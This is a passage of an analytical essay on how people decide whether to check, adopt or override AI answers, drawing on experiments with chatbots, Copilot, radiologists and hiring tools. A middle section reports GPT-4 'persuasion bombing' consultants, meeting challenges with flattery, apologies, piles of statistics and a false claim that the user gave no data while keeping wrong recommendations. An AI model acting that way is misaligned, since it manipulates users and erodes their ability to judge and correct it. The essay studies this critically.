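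So copying could make sense to a participant who assumed that ChatGPT rarely gets such puzzles wrong. Participants in Study 1 had no feedback to correct that assumption, and their main mistake may have been a poor estimate of *q*. This defence is weaker for the incentivised group in Study 3, who had feedback and still followed more than half of the wrong answers they consulted. Some may have decided that 20 cents wasn't worth the effort, but others probably never considered whether it was.

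The rule also adds a condition to Shaw and Nave's concession that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Even when an AI is more accurate than people, its answer is worth checking if the check takes little effort and a mistake would be serious. For example, someone who is worse than a chatbot at solving the lily-pad puzzle can still test the answer 47 by doubling the patch once.

### Cheaper checks and higher rewards

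If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, even roughly, they should follow fewer wrong answers when checking becomes easier or a right answer is worth more. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this with mazes, before AI chatbots were in wide use. Participants had to pick the real exit from four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route crossed a wall, so these participants could check the suggestion by looking for a crossing.

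Without a highlighted route, people followed wrong suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, as we would expect if larger mazes took more effort to solve. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes but reduced overreliance in the largest ones, where it saved the most work. Written directions ("left, up, right") are much harder to follow than a highlighted route. When given these instead, people followed more wrong suggestions than with highlighting, and about as many as with no explanation.

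In a small exploratory test, 15 people saw the part of the route beyond the wall in blue, and none of them followed a wrong suggestion. In another experiment, 114 people solved some mazes for a bonus of one cent each and others for 50 cents each. They followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger.

These results support the view that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. But the mazes made checking unusually easy, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible error, such as crossing a wall. A chatbot's explanation for a wrong answer may contain no error that obvious, and Kim and colleagues' participants often followed wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants had also done practice mazes with feedback, so they already had some idea of how often the AI failed.

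The more recent evidence on chatbots comes mostly from self-reports, which can't show whether people check as often as they claim. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they were more likely to check answers that seemed strange (high *q*) or that mattered more (high *L*). One participant also reported checking more when they knew too little to judge an answer themselves. Yet the study gives lack of knowledge as the reason for most failures to check. Both could be true, since people who know little about a subject have more reason to doubt their own judgement but also find checking slower and less reliable.

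### When errors are rare

As AI systems improve, *q* falls and fewer checks are worth making. When 10% of the AI's answers are wrong, Ruth catches one mistake in every 12 or 13 timetable checks, which take about 25 minutes in total. When 1% are wrong, she needs 125 checks and more than four hours to catch one, while also rejecting two or three right answers.

If Ruth follows the rule, a more accurate chatbot can leave her with more wrong results. When the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, she checks every answer and still gets the wrong bus time in 3.8% of cases. When its error rate falls to 5%, checking is no longer worth the time, so she stops and gets the wrong bus time in 5% of cases. She is still better off, because her average loss, including the time spent checking, falls from 4.3 minutes to 3. But someone who sees only her mistakes might conclude that the better chatbot had made her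 careless.

So far, *d* has stayed at 0.8, but people get worse at catching errors when errors are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper about language models, summarises older research showing that human monitors detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch goes on longer, and that they monitor automated systems less as those systems become more reliable. If Ruth's *d* fell from 0.8 to 0.4, checking would be worthwhile only if *q* were above 13%. Rare errors can therefore make checking less worthwhile both because there are fewer to find and because Ruth is less likely to notice them.

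In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects, errors that the agent gave no sign of. When a silent defect came in the task right after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the pattern suggestive. If the pattern is real, a visible failure makes people more careful for about one task, which would help very little with an AI that rarely fails visibly. Participants often felt confident after missing a defect, and they stayed confident after seeing the previous round's results.

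Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in *Ironies of automation* (1983). According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), she argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while weakening the skills they need for it.

Experience is also a slow way to learn that errors are rare. Ruth would have to check about 45 answers in a row, missing no errors and finding none, before she could be 95% confident that *q* was below her threshold of 6.5%. Even then she would know only the average for the kind of question she had checked, and a chatbot that is right about nearly every weekday bus can still be wrong often about buses on public holidays.

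With a very reliable AI, Ruth would therefore do better to decide in advance which answers to check than to promise to stay alert to every one. She could give priority to answers where a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, she might check the AI's answer about which bus to take to an exam, but not its answer about which bus to take to the shops. As people give AI systems larger tasks, a mistake may also do more harm, so a lower error rate alone doesn't mean that checking has become less important.

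### Leaving the question open

The rule so far applies when Ruth has to settle on an answer, but sometimes she can leave the question open. Suppose the timetable website is down and she thinks there is a 20% chance that the chatbot's bus time is wrong. She would lose 12 minutes on average by relying on it. If she can cycle and arrive only ten minutes later than the bus would, she is better off cycling, which doesn't depend on the answer. In general, leaving a question open is better when *qL* is greater than the loss from doing without an answer.

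Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro studied this option in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, published in July 2026. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would usually get them wrong.

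In Study 1a, participants in the AI group could ask the model live. From Study 1b onwards, they saw one of three stored answers to each question. In Study 4, this answer appeared automatically. In the paid conditions of Studies 2 to 4, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Correct answers are available only for Studies 2 to 4.

| Study | Payment for accuracy | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
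|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", and most of the extra answers they gave were wrong. They also gave fewer correct answers than people without AI, so the AI's effect was not limited to questions they couldn't have answered themselves. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it. Being asked for a rating may have encouraged people to guess, which would explain why so few said "I don't know" in that study even without AI.

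The unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%, close to the roughly 11% that someone would score by copying every stored answer. Copying would earn some marks because, although the researchers describe the stored answers as incorrect, their marking key accepts two of the 18 (a green turtle and a white football kit).

Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions when they were paid and 5.3 when they were not. Among people with AI, payment raised accuracy in all three studies. It also raised their share of declined answers in Studies 3 and 4, where a reminder of the payment appeared with every question, but not in Study 2, where the researchers explained the payment only once. The researchers had expected AI to weaken the effect of payment on declining but found no reliable sign that it did.

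Under the payment rule, an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. The averages imply that paid participants with AI lost 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, and those without it 3 to 7 cents. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing, so too many people in both groups answered.

### What the film questions show

These experiments used questions that the AI gets wrong, which separates the effect of having an answer from the benefit of having a good one. If the AI had been right, people might have said "I don't know" less often because they had learned something. The experiments show that people also replace "I don't know" with a wrong answer, and that they feel much surer afterwards.

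They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. An AI that usually answered correctly might have helped participants, and the researchers say that nobody has tested whether people would give up "I don't know" as readily with such an AI.

The researchers also argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. It was, but participants weren't told how accurate it was. Someone who had found chatbots good at factual questions could reasonably expect this one to know the colour of a football kit. To test whether people defer too readily, researchers would have to tell some participants how often the AI fails on such questions and see whether they decline more often.

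Capraro told IBM Think that people normally move only part of the way towards a human adviser's opinion, whereas these participants seemed to leave the judgement entirely to the AI. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the experiments included no human adviser and participants could not choose an answer partway between, for example, a boar and a crocodile on the bow of a ship.

The effect of payment is better evidence that some participants had doubts. Paid and unpaid participants could get the same advice and knew equally little about its accuracy. If they had all fully trusted the AI, payment would have given them no reason to ask it less often. The paid participants may have relied more on their own memory or looked the answers up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. Either way, some of them must have thought the AI's answer wasn't good enough to rely on with ten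 cents at stake.

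## Checking an AI answer and deciding what to adopt

Some paid participants in the film experiments seem to have doubted the AI's answers, but they couldn't tell from doubt alone which answers were wrong. They needed a check, meaning a step whose result tends to differ depending on whether the answer is right. Ruth can check an answer by solving the problem again, tracing a source, running a test, reading the AI's reasoning, asking the AI to justify its answer or asking a second AI. These methods catch different errors, and some depend heavily on the system that gave the answer.

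### Checks that don't depend on the AI

Suppose a chatbot tells Ruth that 1,347 times 12 is 16,164. She can work it out again by adding 13,470 and 2,694. This would catch almost any slip, but it takes as long as doing the sum without a chatbot. She could also check that the answer ends in 4, because seven times two is 14, and that it is somewhat more than 15,600, which is 1,300 times 12. Those two checks take a few seconds, but a wrong answer of 16,264 would pass both.

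If Ruth checks an AI's answer by solving the problem again, her check is independent only if she puts the AI's answer aside while she works. Even then, she can't catch a mistake that she makes too. If she and the chatbot both answer 100 to the widget puzzle, solving it the same way again will only make her more confident in the wrong answer. Using a different method reduces this risk, so working out how long one machine takes to make one widget is a better check than rereading the puzzle.

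When Ruth traces a source, she can find out in seconds whether the cited article exists, which catches invented references. To find out whether it supports the claim, she has to read the relevant passage, which catches misquotations and exaggerations. Neither step shows that the article is right, and comparing it with other research may take hours. A source she finds herself is more independent than one the chatbot supplied, because the chatbot may have cited only work that agrees with its answer.

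Testing an answer on a known case is often the easiest good check. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot how to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, and it tells her to subtract 32 and halve the result. She knows that water freezes at 32°F, which is 0°C, so she tries 32 and gets 0. The formula passes this test but is wrong, because she should multiply by five-ninths rather than a half. If she had tried the boiling point, 212°F, she would have got 90 instead of 100.

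Such a test doesn't depend on what the chatbot says about its own formula, but it catches only the errors that the chosen case reveals. Similarly, a program that runs without an error message may still calculate the wrong thing. A test is less independent if the AI also wrote it, because the same misunderstanding of the task may affect both the program and the test.

### Reading the AI's reasoning

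Reading the AI's reasoning takes little time and can reveal a false statement or a step that doesn't follow. Ruth could have caught the chatbot's widget error this way, since its explanation contradicted its answer. But the reasoning comes from the same system as the answer, and it can't include a fact the system never had.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested what happens when a person knows something the AI doesn't. Their 752 online participants decided whether to hire job candidates rated from 1 to 5 on education, experience and personality fit. A formula using all three ratings determined the correct decisions, and participants could study ten past decisions to get a sense of the formula.

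For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI saw only education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw personality fit and knew that the AI didn't. For each candidate, they decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for every correct decision. One group saw no reasoning, another saw brief reasoning, and a third saw longer reasoning that reached the same recommendation in three ways.

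| Reasoning shown | Agreed with AI when both had the same information | Agreed with AI when the person knew more | Accuracy gained in the second phase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 |

Seeing the AI's reasoning raised agreement by one or two points when participants and the AI had the same information, and by about four points when the AI lacked a rating that mattered. The effect was therefore largest where participants had the most reason to disagree. The length of the reasoning did not reliably affect agreement. Seeing the reasoning raised agreement even though participants had already committed to their own answers.

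Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning crowds out what only the person knows. "Crowds out" is a strong term, because participants who saw the reasoning still gained more than 80% as much as the others. The gain is also measured from the first phase, where the paper reports that reasoning modestly improved accuracy. That higher starting point makes the later gain smaller, so part of the shortfall may not be lost knowledge.

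Participants saw a tidied version of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. Unedited reasoning might have a different effect, because it often contains hesitations and inconsistencies that could alert a careful reader. But participants could not have learned from any version how a candidate came across in person.

### Asking the same AI to justify itself

Asking a chatbot whether it is sure takes a few seconds and sometimes helps. The model may correct an arithmetic mistake when it goes through the steps again. But if the answer came from false information in its training data, the model's justification will probably draw on the same information.

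Walsh's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports a study of management consultants who tried this. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. They logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

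When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If they pushed further, its replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Later replies combined claims about credibility, logical arguments and attempts at rapport. One apologised for the confusion, then said the consultant did not seem to have provided any financial data. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

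Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants. The smaller figure of 72 may cover only those who tried to validate the model's output, which is how Walsh describes it. The logs are good evidence of what GPT-4 wrote when challenged, but weaker evidence that its arguments changed anyone's mind. Walsh does not say how many consultants gave in. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may respond differently.

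Defending a right answer isn't a fault, since a good human adviser would also produce more evidence when challenged. But GPT-4 defended wrong answers too, so the consultants could learn little from a vigorous defence about whether an answer was right. A chatbot that backed down whenever Ruth objected would be no more useful to her, because it would give up right answers as readily as wrong ones.

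A follow-up question is more useful when Ruth can check the reply somewhere else. If she asks "Which page is that figure on?", she can open the page and look, but asking "Are you sure?" only gets her more text from the chatbot. The researchers also recommend checking facts outside the chat window. They suggest asking for neutral, academic replies too, which may make the arguments easier to resist but won't make them more accurate.

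### Asking a second AI

A second AI is almost as quick to ask. It can catch mistakes specific to the first, such as a misread table or a random slip. It is less likely to catch a mistake that both learned from the same books and websites, or one caused by a misleading question that Ruth pastes into both.

Ruth should ask the second AI before showing it the first one's answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4's supposedly independent diagnoses often repeated the ones physicians had pasted in, and an answer from another chatbot could influence an AI in the same way. If the two systems disagree, Ruth knows that at least one is wrong but not which, so she still needs another way to decide.

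Randazzo and colleagues recommend that companies use "judge agents", AI systems used only to criticise the output of other AI systems. Telling a second AI to find faults may make it less likely to repeat the first one's error, but it may also produce objections to correct answers, and someone then has to sort the good objections from the bad.

### What people say they check

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 usable real examples of generative AI use from 319 people who used it at work at least once a week. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of these examples, or 59%. The table shows how many people described each way of inspecting the AI's output.

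| What they did | Participants (of 319) |
|---|---|
| Compared the output with clear criteria, such as their instructions or whether code ran | 125 |
| Compared it with outside sources | 114 |
| Judged it by looser standards, such as relevance or feasibility | 77 |
| Looked up the sources that the AI had cited | 23 |

These checks vary in quality. A job seeker looked at the websites of companies the AI had listed and found no such vacancy. A currency trader judged the AI's suggested strategies by whether the ideas flowed logically, which is a weaker check because a losing strategy can also be presented logically.

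The counts come from written answers to open questions, so they may miss people who used a method without mentioning it. Before answering, participants also saw examples of critical thinking, including checking the accuracy of code, which may have influenced what they described. The table therefore shows what people think of as checking more reliably than how often they do it.

People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task or evaluate the output were more likely to. This suggests that people may check most where they find checking easiest, although errors may be more common where they know less. Some participants said that unfamiliar subjects made it hard to improve the AI's responses.

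Lee and colleagues also point out that someone who uses an AI's text without changing a word may have examined it carefully first.

*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) presents a questionnaire that measures, among other things, how much people verify an AI's output and its sources. People with higher scores checked more often and in more ways, and were more accurate at fact-checking. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching someone to check more often would make them more accurate.

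### Believing an answer and being able to prove it

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university of applied sciences in three waves over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. For hard problems, the most common sequence in the last wave was to think, search the internet, ask ChatGPT and then work further on the result. Between the first and last waves, the share of participants who followed this sequence rose from 14.3% to 39.1%, and the share who used AI to check correctness rose from 52.4% to 69.6%.

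Over the same period, the share who felt able to check solutions to difficult problems rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%. With groups this small, a few people can cause such a change, and the participants were not all the same in every wave. People may also have become more realistic about their ability to check.

Participants also solved four maths problems, from finding 20% of 150 to choosing the most profitable plan under a set of constraints. On the profit problem in the last wave, 93.8% of those who gave a view thought their solution was correct, and 80.0% said they could prove it, but only 11 of the 23 submitted solutions (47.8%) were correct. The paper's summary table gives 13.0% for the same problem, which conflicts with its own count.

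The 93.8% and 47.8% figures don't cover the same people, so the gap between them is less exact than it looks. In a group this size, 93.8% must mean 15 of 16 people. Even so, if all 15 submitted a solution, at least four of them believed in a wrong one, because only 11 solutions were correct.

Hümmer and colleagues see the bottleneck for people who work with AI shifting from producing solutions to verifying them. The profit problem shows why verifying can be hard. Checking the proposed plan against the constraints shows whether it is allowed, but not whether another allowed plan would earn more. Someone who checked only the constraints could honestly believe they had proved the answer.

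### Accepting first and checking later

People don't always check an AI's answer before they accept it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied 21 programmers who used an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. Each programmer worked on a task for up to 20 minutes, then watched a recording of the session and labelled what they had been doing at each moment.

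Checking suggestions took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, including writing new code. The programmers accepted about a third of the suggestions, and in 61 segments they said they had accepted code without fully verifying it and planned to look at it later. Some did this to see the code with its normal colouring, which Copilot added only after they accepted it. Others did it to see where the next lines led, since one line can refer to a function that Copilot suggests only later.

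The programmers went straight on to checking after 54% of these postponements. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted provisionally, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that postponing led to worse code, because programmers who checked first could reject bad suggestions, which then weren't counted among the accepted ones.

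The time people take to accept an AI answer can understate how much they check it, because some checking happens afterward. A programmer who accepts code two seconds after it appears may spend the next five minutes testing it. Mozannar and colleagues found that counting the work done after acceptance nearly doubled their estimate of the time programmers spent on Copilot's suggestions.

The study is old, and Copilot has changed a great deal since. People who use AI agents to carry out whole tasks usually see the work only when it is finished, so postponed checking becomes normal. The programmers in 2022 still had the new code in front of them as they carried on, but someone who receives finished work may have no reminder of what still needs checking. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often missed defects that the agent gave no sign of.

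### Adopting all of an answer or only part of it

Most longer AI answers consist of several claims or steps, and a check may support only some of them. A person can then adopt part of the answer, as a programmer does when accepting ten lines of code and rewriting three.

People can safely keep the parts of an AI answer that pass a check only if those parts don't depend on others that fail. Suppose a chatbot recommends a clothing brand because its sales grew by 30%, and Ruth finds that they grew by 3%. She needs to reconsider the recommendation as well as correct the number, because the recommendation was based on it. But if the chatbot also listed the brand's shops correctly, she can still use the list.

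Sometimes the AI's answer is best treated as one estimate to weigh against one's own. When Ruth guessed that the jar held 400 sweets and the chatbot estimated 600, she settled on 450. Whether that was a good compromise depends on how accurate each of them usually is. If neither tends to guess too high or too low and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the chatbot's estimate is

*s*² / (*s*² + *t*²)

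where *s* is the typical size of Ruth's error and *t* the typical size of the chatbot's (strictly, their standard deviations). If Ruth is typically off by 100 sweets and the chatbot by 50, the weight is 0.8, and she should have moved to 560. If they tend to make the same mistakes, combining their estimates helps less.

The hiring experiment called for similar weighing. Chen and colleagues' formula gave education a weight of 1, experience 1.2 and personality fit 1.5. Suppose a candidate rated 3 on everything has an even chance of being the right hire. A candidate rated 4 for both education and experience then looks about 90% likely to be the right hire if their personality rating is unknown and we assume it is average. If the participant knows that the rating is 1, the chance falls to about 31%.

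The AI in this example interpreted the two ratings correctly, so the participant has no reason to discard its assessment. She should start from it and add what she knows about the candidate's personality. That takes more work than agreeing or disagreeing, particularly when the AI gives only "hire" or "don't hire" and not the 90%.

### What a passed check should do to confidence

If an answer passes a check, Ruth should be more confident in it than before, but how much more depends on the check. With *q*, *d* and *a* as in the rule for when to check (the chances that the answer is wrong, that the check catches a wrong answer and that it rejects a right one), the chance that an answer is still wrong after it passes is:

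*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)]

The table uses made-up values of *d* and *a* for an answer that starts with a 20% chance of being wrong. The rows for a second AI assume that the question has two possible answers.

| Check | *d* | *a* | Chance wrong if it passes | Chance wrong if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking the answer up in a good source | 0.8 | 0.02 | 5% | 91% |
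| Second AI, unrelated errors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6% | 50% |
| Second AI that repeats 70% of the first one's errors | 0.3 | 0.2 | 18% | 27% |
| Asking the same AI, which stands by 95% of its answers, right or wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20% | 20% |

Asking the same AI again gives Ruth no more reason to trust the answer, although a confident reply may make her feel surer. The two rows for a second AI show that agreement between systems is nearly as reassuring as a good source if their mistakes are unrelated, but means very little if they share most of their mistakes.

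The right response to a failed check also depends on how good the check is. Ruth can usually reject the chatbot's answer if a good source contradicts it. But if the contradiction comes from a second AI with unrelated errors, the answer is as likely to be right as wrong, so she should look further before deciding.

Repeating a check may add nothing, because if Ruth misread the timetable the first time, she may misread it the same way again. A different check of the same quality, with errors unrelated to those of the first, would reduce the 5% to about 1%.

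A passed check should raise Ruth's confidence only in what it tested. The freezing-point test was good evidence that the temperature formula worked for freezing water, but it didn't test the multiplier. If one detail in a chatbot's reply turns out to be wrong, she has some reason to trust the unchecked details less, since whatever caused the error may have affected them too.

### A claim with a citation

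Suppose Ruth is writing an essay about what makes people think carefully. A chatbot tells her that hard-to-read fonts make people reason better and cites a 2007 experiment by Adam Alter and colleagues in which 400 Princeton students solved more puzzles when the print was hard to read.

She asks a second chatbot, which agrees. That should hardly affect her confidence, because both chatbots could easily have learned the claim from the same popular books.

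She then finds the original article. Students with the harder print did solve more puzzles, but the experiment had 40 students, not the 400 the chatbot gave.

She can't tell from the article whether the general claim holds, because one experiment may have been a fluke. She searches for later attempts to repeat the experiment and finds the pooled analysis by Meyer and colleagues, in which the benefit disappeared.

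Ruth writes that a 2007 experiment with 40 students found a benefit from hard-to-read print, but that the pooled experiments found none. She keeps the chatbot's reference and its account of the original result, corrects the number of students and rejects the conclusion. She can be confident in this because she has read both articles. If the chatbot had also told her that hard-to-read fonts improve memory, she would need to check that separately.

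### Checks in name only

Ruth could have opened the article without checking the chatbot's claim against it. The clearest sign of this would be that nothing in the article would have changed her answer, because she had already decided to use the claim.

A less obvious sign is that the check tests something easier than the claim. It is easier to confirm that a source exists than that it supports a statement, and easier to confirm that a program runs than that its results are right. Someone can do the easy check carefully and then feel sure of the claim itself. That confidence may even come before any check. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants found an answer more credible just because it came with links.

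People can also keep checking until something agrees with the answer they want. If Ruth asks up to three chatbots, stopping at the first one that agrees with her, she will probably find support for many wrong answers. Deciding beforehand which source or test will settle the question makes this harder.

Over many answers, the number of errors a person finds can suggest whether they are really checking. If a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and Ruth's checks catch 80% of its errors, then 50 checks should turn up about eight mistakes. If she has found none, the chatbot may be more accurate than she assumed, or she may be looking at its answers without testing them.

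You couldn't tell which it was from a record of her clicks. If she had opened the 2007 article, seen that the title matched and closed the tab, the record would show that she had consulted the source, and her essay would still mention 400 students.

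## Overriding the AI, and when overriding is right

Ruth may still disagree with the chatbot after doing all the checking she has time for. She should keep her own answer if she is more likely than the chatbot to be right when they disagree. This can be false even if she is usually right.

### Who is right when they disagree

Take again a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. This time the questions have many possible answers, and when both are wrong they never give the same one. Over 100 questions, we would expect these results:

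| Person | AI | Questions | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | No |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | No |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | No |

The person and the AI disagree on 28 questions. The person is right on 8 of these (29%), the AI is right on 18, and neither is right on the other two. The person answers 80 questions correctly, but the AI also answers 72 of those correctly, so the two agree on most of the questions she gets right.

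She scores 80 if she always keeps her own answer and 90 if she always follows the AI. To beat 90, she has to override selectively. She gains a right answer each time she overrides on one of the 8 questions where only she is right, and loses one each time she overrides on one of the 18 where only the AI is right. She therefore comes out ahead only if her override rate on the 8 is more than 2.25 times her rate on the 18 (18 divided by 8). If she overrides on 60% of the 8 and 30% of the 18, she clearly has some ability to tell them apart, but she scores 89.4, slightly less than if she had always followed the AI.

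Noticing that the AI is wrong isn't enough, since the person's own answer may be wrong too, as in the failed overrides in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The condition also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a radiologist sees a possible tumour and the AI doesn't, a 29% chance that she is right is a good reason to order another scan.

### Private information and known weaknesses

Overriding makes more sense when the AI is weak on the kind of question being asked. Suppose Ruth knows that the chatbot is right about only 60% of buses on public holidays, while she is still right about 80%. Out of 100 holiday buses, they would disagree on 52. Ruth would be right about 32 of these and the chatbot about 12, so she should normally override it. If their errors are unrelated, she should favor whichever of them is more accurate on that kind of question, regardless of how accurate they are on others.

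Ruth may also have information that the chatbot lacks. Suppose they disagree about the time of an ordinary weekday bus, where the odds are 18 to 8 in the chatbot's favour, but that morning she saw a notice at the stop about a route change. If she would be nine times as likely to see such a notice when her time is right as when the chatbot's is, the odds become 72 to 18 in her favour. If the evidence favoured her answer by a factor of less than 2.25, the chatbot would still be more likely to be right.

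The evidence has to be new to the chatbot. If the chatbot had already taken the route change into account, Ruth would be wrong to count the notice against its answer. Her own confidence is useful evidence only if she is right more often when she feels sure.

### Child-welfare screeners with faulty scores

Most field studies of overriding concern older prediction tools. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines one used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, and they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the cases it flagged as most serious. A software fault fed wrong inputs into some of the scores, which let the researchers later compare the workers' decisions with the scores the tool should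 have shown.

Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since the agency accepted more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Workers also investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged cases.

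The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct data. Someone judging a case from these sources would override wrong scores more often than right ones, even without suspecting an error. But the workers didn't ignore the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the cases that a correct score would have flagged, up from 58% before.

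These workers had good information that the faulty scores lacked, and they had learned the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started after the tool was introduced would do as well. Most of the errors in the scores were also small, and the researchers could not vary the workers' training or access to records to see whether either explained their performance.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

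Extra information doesn't guarantee good overrides. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could also use interviews and CVs, and could hire whoever they preferred.

The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant and left a yellow or green one unhired. Across groups of applicants, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions on average. Introducing the test had increased how long new workers stayed by about a quarter. But managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were 6% to 7% shorter. Length of stay matters in these jobs because workers spend their first weeks in paid training, and half of those who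 left did so within 99 days.

Some managers may have made more exceptions because their green applicants were unusually weak or had turned down offers, which the data don't record. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. In the firms that measured output per hour, managers who made more exceptions showed no sign of hiring more productive workers.

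The study compares managers with each other, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who makes only a few may have good reasons for them. But if exceptions had mostly reflected useful private information, managers who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer. These managers seem to have overestimated how well what they learned from interviews predicted who would stay.

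### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in 2023, in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an image-recognition AI's estimates of how likely certain abnormalities were. The experiment separately varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. The researchers used the pooled opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

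The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own closer to them but became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's estimates made radiologists more accurate when they were unsure, but less accurate when they were already confident that an abnormality was absent or when the AI's estimate was uncertain.

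Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading. Both were based on the same X-ray, so the AI's agreement with them was weaker evidence than they thought. The researchers calculate that, as long as radiologists make these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone.

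Radiologists can also defer to AI too easily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The review reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The higher figures include the benefit of a correct suggestion, so the drop overstates how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with no advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the later ones.

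### Doctors using language models

Recent medical studies show how often professionals override a language model when they should. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI called CORA with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

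The physicians switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one 64.3% of the time, and kept a right answer when CORA's was wrong 64.6% of the time. The rates are nearly equal, but one situation was far more common than the other. The table counts the decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

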